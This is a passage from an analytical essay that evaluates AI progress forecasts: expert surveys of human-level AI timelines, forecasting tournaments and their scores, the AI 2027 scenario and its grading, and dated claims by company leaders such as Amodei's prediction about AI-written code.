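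AI Impacts assigns questions to respondents at random, so the gap probably doesn't come from one group being more optimistic than the other. The most likely cause is what people think about as they answer. Respondents asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may notice obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. The later date isn't necessarily more thoughtful, though, because thinking of the hardest job they can also encourages people to imagine that it will never be automated. The researchers' record on hard intellectual tasks, described below, is a reason to distrust that feeling.

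The way respondents are asked to state their odds has a smaller effect. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses two versions of the timing questions. In the fixed-probability version, people say how many years it will take before the chance of HLMI reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. In the fixed-year version, they say how likely HLMI is within certain numbers of years. Answers to the fixed-year version imply later dates, though a person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both. For instance, a researcher might say the chance of HLMI will reach 50 percent in 2043, but put the chance of HLMI within twenty years at only 25 percent. Each respondent sees one version throughout, and the published date combines the two.

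Combining respondents' forecasts takes some judgement. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only three data points, each pairing a year with a probability. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then merges the curves into one. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 5 percent chance within 10 years, 10 percent within 20 and 30 percent within 50. The researcher hasn't given a date for a 50 percent chance, so that date depends on the curve the analyst chose. These choices help explain why publications give slightly different dates for the same survey. For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts reports 2061 and Zhang and colleagues report 2058.

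The 69-year difference matters far more than the three-year one. It is five times as large as the well-known shift between 2022 and 2023, so 2047 can't be taken as the date AI researchers believe in. Changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed the same and any bias it causes should be similar from one survey to the next. In 2023 the answers on full automation also moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The surveys therefore provide fairly good evidence that researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, but much weaker evidence of when they expect it.

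### Who answers

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15 percent of them took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate for mailing lists this long was about 10 percent. Grace and colleagues paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end.

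Because 85 percent of the researchers did not respond, a large bias is still possible in principle. Critics have mostly worried about the answers on risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. The best reply is AI Impacts' finding that respondents who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance, 5 percent, of human extinction or something similarly bad as everyone else did. People who had hardly thought about the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote their fears.

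That comparison doesn't settle whether the dates are biased. Grace and colleagues also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84 percent as likely to take part as the average, and they expected HLMI sooner. Correcting for this would make the overall date earlier. In 2016 respondents from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. Both groups read papers from the same conferences and worked with the same methods, so neither can have been relying much on technical knowledge that the other lacked.

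A higher response rate can't correct for the choice of population. Everyone on the mailing list had chosen a career in AI, and Sarma and colleagues warn that such people may be unusually optimistic about the field's potential. But people who publish at conferences include many academics, who may be more doubtful than the people building the largest systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and universities such as Stanford. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. Company researchers' views deserve attention because they see unreleased systems sooner, but they also have more to gain if the optimistic view is right. A sample of 25 is too small to show which of these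 explains the difference.

A larger survey, led by Cian O'Donovan of University College London, had about 4,250 respondents but a response rate of only 4 percent. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51 percent agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI. O'Donovan's team concluded that the researchers closest to the technology are less certain about it than its public champions, a pattern they described as "distance lends enchantment". This fits the contrast between the surveys and the famous predictions, but a respondent who called AGI inevitable could expect it in 2035 or in 2150.

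### Narrower tasks and what happened

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys also gave dates for specific tasks, 32 in the 2016 survey and 39 in the 2023 survey. Some of these dates can already be checked, but many are hard to judge. One task, for example, was to beat the best human players of the computer game StarCraft II by watching the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, but its view of the game differed somewhat from a human player's, and it did not reliably beat the best players.

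The ten tasks below have fairly clear outcomes. A task counts as on time if AI managed it within a year of the date researchers gave for a 50% chance of success.

| Task | Survey | Even odds by about | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not done by then | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | A program beat elite professionals in 2019 | On time |
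| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not done by then | Late |
| Write simple algorithms in the language Python | 2016 | 2024 | Done in 2021 | Early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Done by 2023 | Early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Done in 2025 | Early |
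| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2016 | 2060 | Done by 2026 | Early |
| Build a website that processes payments, from scratch | 2023 | 2028 | Done by 2026 | Early |
| Download a large language model and train it further | 2023 | 2028 | Done by 2026 | Early |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | 2054 | Done in 2026 | Early |

Of the ten tasks, seven were early, one was on time and two were late. This count overstates how pessimistic the researchers were, because a task expected in 2050 can appear in a table made in 2026 only if AI did it early. A fairer test counts only the first five tasks, whose expected dates have arrived. Of these, two were early, one was on time and two were late. That is about right for dates that each had even odds of being met, although five tasks are far too few to show that the researchers were well calibrated.

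In 2016, respondents expected only three of the 32 tasks to take AI more than thirty years: the Putnam contest, proving publishable theorems and writing a bestselling book. AI did the two mathematical tasks within about ten years. Selection can't explain this, because respondents had considered these tasks the hardest.

The most striking failure was the forecast of when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median date given by respondents in December 2024 was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.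 By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

A median date of 2054 leaves some chance of an early success. If the chance were the same every year, even odds by 2054 would imply roughly a 4 percent chance within the first 21 months. The respondents could therefore have thought the event possible but unlikely.

Todd made a similar mistake, giving a 7 percent chance of such a result by December 2027, and suggests this came from expecting a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, which AI was already learning to do, and having new insights. Armstrong and Sotala drew much the same line between grind and insight in 2012, and they were right that nobody can predict when an insight will come. But most researchers failed to allow for the possibility that insights could come sooner than they expected.

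Subtracting 28 years from every other date in the surveys would be wrong. Mathematical proofs are made entirely of symbols, and a computer can check many of them, so a system can practise on enormous numbers of problems and learn which attempts succeeded. Folding laundry offers neither advantage. The two late tasks, laundry and Angry Birds, both depend on predicting how physical objects will behave, though the objects in Angry Birds are simulated. HLMI has to do every task, including the ones machines take longest to learn. The failure on mathematics is good evidence that researchers can misjudge a hard intellectual task by decades, but only weak evidence that they have misjudged the physical ones.

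### After human-level AI

The surveys mostly asked for dates for human-level AI or HLMI, and less often how soon superintelligence would follow. Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected it less than 30 years later. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years. Typical researchers therefore took Good's intelligence explosion seriously as a possibility but did not expect it to be quick. On these estimates, if HLMI arrived in 2060, superintelligence would most probably follow in the last third of the century.

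Some of the caution comes from doubts about present methods. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question didn't mention a date, though people often cite the result as a prediction that AGI is far off. A researcher can believe that another idea is needed and still expect somebody to find it within five years. It's also unclear what counted as a current approach. Companies had recently begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and respondents may have disagreed about whether that was a new method. AGI has not arrived, so the 76 percent have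 not been proved wrong.

The surveys also show that optimism about dates is only loosely connected to optimism about results. Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. In the 2019 survey, the average expectation fell between neutral and "on balance good". In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Of the researchers who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good ones.

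Of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for their own use. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

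## Forecasts scored against what happened

Most of the dates in the surveys are too far off to check. In forecasting tournaments, people predict what will happen in the next few months or years, and the organisers specify what will count as an answer and score everyone once the date has passed. The method first succeeded with political questions. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. By tracking accuracy, the organisers could identify people and methods that did much better than simple baselines.

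In forecasting tournaments since 2021, forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would score on tests. Until recently, superforecasters underestimated it more than AI experts did. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests have been less accurate, with some overestimating the effects and others underestimating them.

### The Metaculus questions

The forecasting website Metaculus ran an early contest with the AI Index, a project that publishes statistics on AI, from December 2018 to December 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that participants made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions, and that those resolved by then had an average Brier score of 0.146. Always giving a 62 percent chance to the outcome that later occurred would earn about the same score. This is modestly better than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time.

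Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Muehlhauser had studied old forecasts, commissioned a larger set of questions in 2019 and offered prizes. The tournament had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked whether the forecasts leaned towards fast or slow progress. Each forecast was a spread of probabilities over possible values, so Prieto could see where the true value fell in it. If forecasters have no bias, true values should land evenly across the spread, with as many in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth.

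Across all the questions, the true values did land evenly, but this was because two opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems, and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of papers in branches of AI. Prieto doubts, with good reason, that these errors show AI improving quickly in the laboratory while the world paid less attention than forecasters expected. The computing questions were mostly about supercomputers that run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends heavily on when conferences set their deadlines.

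The forecasts were also not very accurate. About 70 percent of them scored better than a forecast made with no knowledge, which would spread probability evenly over the whole range of possible answers. Despite the prizes, the average score was well below the website's usual one. When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic, and the true value fell in the bottom tenth of their range more often than between there and the middle. Surprisingly, forecasts were no less accurate on questions that closed about two years before their answers were known than on those that closed less than a year before.

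### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, began a narrower contest in August 2021. On the forecasting site Hypermind, between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became well known. MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong high-school students, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level.

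In the first year, the forecasters badly underestimated progress on two of the four benchmarks. Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected about 13 percent on MATH and thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely, but the best system scored 50 percent. On MMLU they expected 57 percent and the result was 68 percent. Their other two forecasts were closer. The score on a test of recognising actions in videos was two points above the forecast, and the score on a test of whether image recognition can withstand deliberate tampering was about four points below it.

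The MATH result also shows how much the accuracy of a benchmark forecast can depend on luck. Google's Minerva, which set the top score, came out on the day the question closed. The best score before it was about 7 percent, so if Google had waited one more day, the same forecasters would have been too optimistic. But timing doesn't fully explain the error, because other forecasts also underestimated progress. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast. Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did.

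In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with the results, which were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. He was slightly too optimistic about MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. The combined Metaculus forecast did a little better than his. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

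Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, which few forecasters do, so he could check whether he had been right by accident. He named most of the sources of improvement on MATH, including better ways of getting a model to reason in steps. But he forgot that developers would also train larger models on more data, and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some ways, for example if its developers train it on less mathematics.

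The forecasts were better in the second year than in the first, but the two years are sometimes treated as a single failure. Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's 2023 article as evidence that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress, and quote its phrase about results in the "far right tail" of the forecasts. That phrase refers to the Hypermind forecasts from the first year. The second year's results suggest that people can forecast well one year ahead if they are careful and have just been badly surprised. Two benchmarks are too few to establish this, and Steinhardt notes that experts who choose to publish forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't.

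### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) compared the two kinds of forecaster directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. Participants first forecast alone and then discussed the questions in groups of their own kind, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members argued and forecast again. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030.

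By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned what AI could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
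| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but neither group did well. On the Olympiad question, a forecaster who gave 8.6 percent would have a Brier score of 0.84, and one who gave 2.3 percent would have 0.95.

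These four questions are far from independent. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all measure language models, and the same advances raised all three scores. The Olympiad has harder problems of the kind found in MATH. A forecaster who underestimated language models would have been wrong on all four questions.

Over all 38 questions, the experts had no advantage over the superforecasters, and even within their own fields their accuracy was almost identical. Green technology helps explain why. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but they removed about 10,000. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more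 accurate about the first and less accurate about the second. Enthusiasm for their own subjects would produce the same pattern, so the experts' better results on AI are weak evidence that they understood it better.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both methods. On the AI questions, though, a forecast of no change would have done terribly. Still, the result suggests that forecasters should have a specific reason for departing from a measured trend.

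Discussion did not always improve forecasts. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters predicted the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2030. The experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters but lowered them after the debates, and the two groups ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

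The organisers had hoped to learn whether good short-term forecasters held distinctive views about the long term, since others could then give those views more weight. But the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Those estimates don't cover when AGI will arrive, but a later survey directly compared accuracy with predictions of when AGI will arrive.

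### The 2025 survey

That survey came from AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public. Around the start of 2025 it asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 answered. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, analysed the results. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Of the 73 percent who reported experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, making the group far more optimistic about dates than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

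During the survey OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which raised several of the starting scores.

| What they forecast | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's result | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
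| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

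The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. Forecasts made before o3 came out were about 30 percent too low and those made afterwards were about 10 percent too high, so the errors partly offset each other in the overall median. The OSWorld figures are only roughly comparable, because its makers changed most of the tasks in July.

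These forecasters did better than those of 2021 and 2022 because they were looking only one year ahead, had seen the earlier surprises, and already expected fast progress. They did worse on Cybench because few of them simply extended the existing scores. Several wrote that the test looked hard, or that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that made their models look dangerous.

The same people did worse on events outside the benchmarks. Their revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, and the out-of-date starting figure explains little of that error. The correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion. The boldest forecasters commonly expected revenue to triple, which would have brought it to about $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. On the benchmarks, between 70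 and 87 percent of those ranges contained it, close to the expected 80 percent, but on revenue only 58 percent did.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability of models to act on their own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50 percent each time. The main mistake was to doubt that models would soon give real help to people with little training in biology.

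By contrast, forecasts of public concern were too high. Some respondents expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading political issue in 2025, but it barely registered as one. Epoch AI suggests that people who work on a technology tend to overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that would often arise by chance (p = 0.39). A year of clearly scored questions therefore did not show which group's HLMI dates were more credible.

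### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to question it every month through 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent a few weeks after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030. But the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. As one reader pointed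 out, earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though no single model had solved more than one. The forecast was still clearly too low, but the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest.

A question about task time horizons turned out similarly. It used a stricter version of the measure, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

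Superforecasters had been slower than experts to expect rapid progress, but they changed their minds more once they saw it. By then they expected models to reach eight hours on this measure in 2028, while experts expected 2030 and the public 2037. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's eventual effect on society about twice as much as experts had.

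Todd, a member of the panel, scored its forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and experts somewhat less. He thought company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. In 2025, the panel's median expert also gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over those years, that is about a 5 percent chance by September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems.

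Forecasts of AI adoption and revenue were also too low, though by less. Most of the panel expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on total employment or economic output.

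Todd identifies two mistakes in his reasoning. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2 percent to 4 percent is a doubling, and an equally large advance from 10 percent would take the score to 20, not 12. He had corrected both by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were better.

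Scoring forecasts before their dates makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. Underestimates show up first, because AI can pass a forecast for December 2026 in April but can't fall short of it until December is over. Such a count leaves out Todd's own revenue forecast, for example. He expected $225 billion by the end of the year and now thinks that may be too high, but in October it was not yet a miss. The FrontierMath forecasts will still be too low at the end of the year, because a record score can't fall.

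### Two scenarios

A few forecasters have written stories of the future rather than answers to separate questions. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021, described the next five years of AI year by year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years since. That is impressive for a story written before ChatGPT, but it is one reader's impression, and Alexander had by then co-written Kokotajlo's next scenario. Nobody can say how much of the story was right, or how surprising it was, because it has no list of separate claims with a probability for each.

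The next scenario was easier to score because it contained many numbers that others could check. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), told the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over first its programming and then its research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later because they thought a long delay more likely than a very early arrival. They therefore expected events to happen somewhat later than in the story.

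*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured how far reality lagged behind the AI 2027 story. It gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast, and put the overall pace at about 65 percent of the story's. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. At that pace, an event that the story placed two years after publication would happen 27 to 34 months after it.

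Individual predictions varied much more in accuracy than the average suggests. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the story's $18 billion. The story put the best SWE-bench Verified score at 85 percent by mid-2025, but it was 74.5 percent. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the story's least accurate number was for public concern about AI, which respondents to the 2025 survey had also misjudged. In the story's section on mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power for them a national priority, but Lifland and colleagues see no sign that this has happened.

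The overall pace is a rough estimate, partly because the people grading the story helped to write it. Some grades depend on their own estimates, such as how much AI speeds up research inside companies, and they have since lowered their estimate of that speedup at the time the story began. The rise from 65 percent to between 70 and 90 partly reflects newer data, but they also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which progress had been far behind the forecast. The result also depends on the method of averaging. In the first grading, an average over categories gave about 65 percent or a little less, while the median over individual predictions was 84 percent.

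Still, a story that most readers considered extreme in April 2025 described the next 16 months better than most expert forecasts did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research had moved about five months ahead of the story's timeline, based on a METR estimate with a wide range.

Members of the same group also entered the 2025 survey, which ranked them against other forecasters. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from their AI Futures Project, reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. They did especially well at predicting AI's hacking skills, which improved faster than most people expected, and public concern, which grew more slowly. Their worst forecasts overestimated progress on the programming and machine-learning benchmarks. The ranking is better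 evidence of skill than the graded story, though it lists only forecasters who were willing to be named.

### From test scores to superintelligence

No benchmark in these contests measures superintelligence, and a high score can mean less than the benchmark's name suggests. RE-Bench is meant to track whether AI can do machine-learning research, and by the end of 2025 the best system had passed the human experts' baseline. But it has only seven tasks, each with a clear goal and quick feedback, while real research involves large bodies of code and many tasks under way at once. Epoch AI points out that a good score doesn't imply that AI could take over the research.

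This is why two well-informed people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about AGI by decades. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 when the two debated, while Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away. Erdil could expect fast progress on benchmarks and still hold this view, because he thinks they are a poor measure of progress towards AGI. More accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle that dispute, but questions about revenue, employment and completed research projects might help.

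The LEAP panel's forecast dates for AGI have not moved nearly as close as the benchmark results might suggest. The panel defined AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

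Experts put the chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, assuming AGI arrives this century. Given an 80 percent chance of that, the conditional chance must reach 62.5 percent for the overall chance to be 50 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), so their even-odds date is probably in the late 2050s. The same panel had just seen its end-of-year forecast for task time horizons nearly come true in three weeks.

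The XPT will provide a more direct check in 2030, when its question on whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists can be scored. In 2022, experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters gave it 1 percent. If Bostrom has done so, those answers will have Brier scores of 0.83 and 0.98, both very poor. If he hasn't, both groups will score close to zero, and the result will barely distinguish them.

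## Dated claims by company leaders and by sceptics

The most widely heard forecasts about AI come from the leaders of AI companies and their best-known critics. Both groups usually make them in interviews, without probabilities, and seldom have to answer for them later. Readers can check both sides' forecasts in the same way, by establishing exactly what each person predicted and when, and whether it happened by the stated date. Since 2015, leaders have been fairly good at predicting what AI would do at a computer, but bad at predicting its effects on cars and jobs. Sceptics have been right mostly about cars, robots and the economy.

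Several websites collect failed predictions, which makes them useful for finding claims but not for estimating how often such claims fail. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 people, all of them wrong, because it includes only failed predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also accepts successes, and by August 2026 one of its five settled forecasts had come true. But it concentrates on the most prominent predictions, and five is too few for a success rate to mean much. Lists also shorten what people said. The ledger counts Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, but Altman wrote that January only that "we may see" the first ones do so.

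### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On March 10, 2025, he predicted that AI would soon write 90 percent of the code: "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He was more careful about the next step, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Three days later, a picture caption in Fore (2025), *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, left out the "may" and had Amodei saying that AI will be writing all code by the same time next year.

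Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, and nobody counts all the world's code, so the evidence comes from partial measures. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in 30 million changes on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates that result to the end of 2024, just before Amodei spoke. For the second quarter of 2026, DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* gives an average of 51.9 percent, based on programmers' own estimates. Amplifying (2026) found visible signs of an AI agent on 17.8 percent of a sample of recent proposed changes to public code, which is a minimum because much AI-written code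 carries no such sign.

Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, gives the company's official figures. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025, gives an outside estimate by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety.

| Date | Code | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Python functions by US programmers on GitHub | 29% |
| Before late February 2025 | Code merged at Anthropic | A few percent |
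| October 2025 | Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% (outside estimate) |
| May 2026 | Code merged at Anthropic | More than 80% |
| April to June 2026 | Average across programmers surveyed by DX | 51.9% |
| December 2026 | Proposed changes to public code on GitHub | At least 17.8% |

Amodei's forecast was false for code in general in September 2025 and still false the following summer. For Anthropic's own code, it was at least eight months late. Redwood Research interprets "three to six months" as roughly a 65 percent chance by the six-month mark, which would earn a Brier score of 0.42, worse than answering 50 percent. Even so, AI's share of Anthropic's code rose from a few percent to about half in roughly eight months. Someone who had expected it to reach only 10 percent would have been wrong by as much as Amodei. In the same week as Amodei's forecast, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna,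 said 20 to 30 percent was more realistic, a level the industry also went on to pass.

Amodei's later comments are more troubling than the forecast. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Redwood Research thinks those teams were a minority. It allows that the share might have been closer to 90 percent if one counts scripts that were run once and discarded, but few listeners would have understood him that way.

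The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. Suppose a team still writes 100 lines a day, as it always has, while its AI adds 900 lines that nobody would otherwise have written. AI then writes 90 percent of the code without having replaced any of the team's work. John Gruber, who had saved Amodei's claim for a year expecting it to look foolish, made a similar point in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). He had no measurement, but he thought that the 90 percent might well be true by March 2026 and that much of the code belonged to programs that would not have existed before. Anthropic's figures for research work are much lower than those for code. In September, the company said Claude leads about a quarter of that work, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

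### Other dates from company leaders

The table lists Amodei's claim and seven others. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Elon Musk leads Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

| Who and when | What they expected | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
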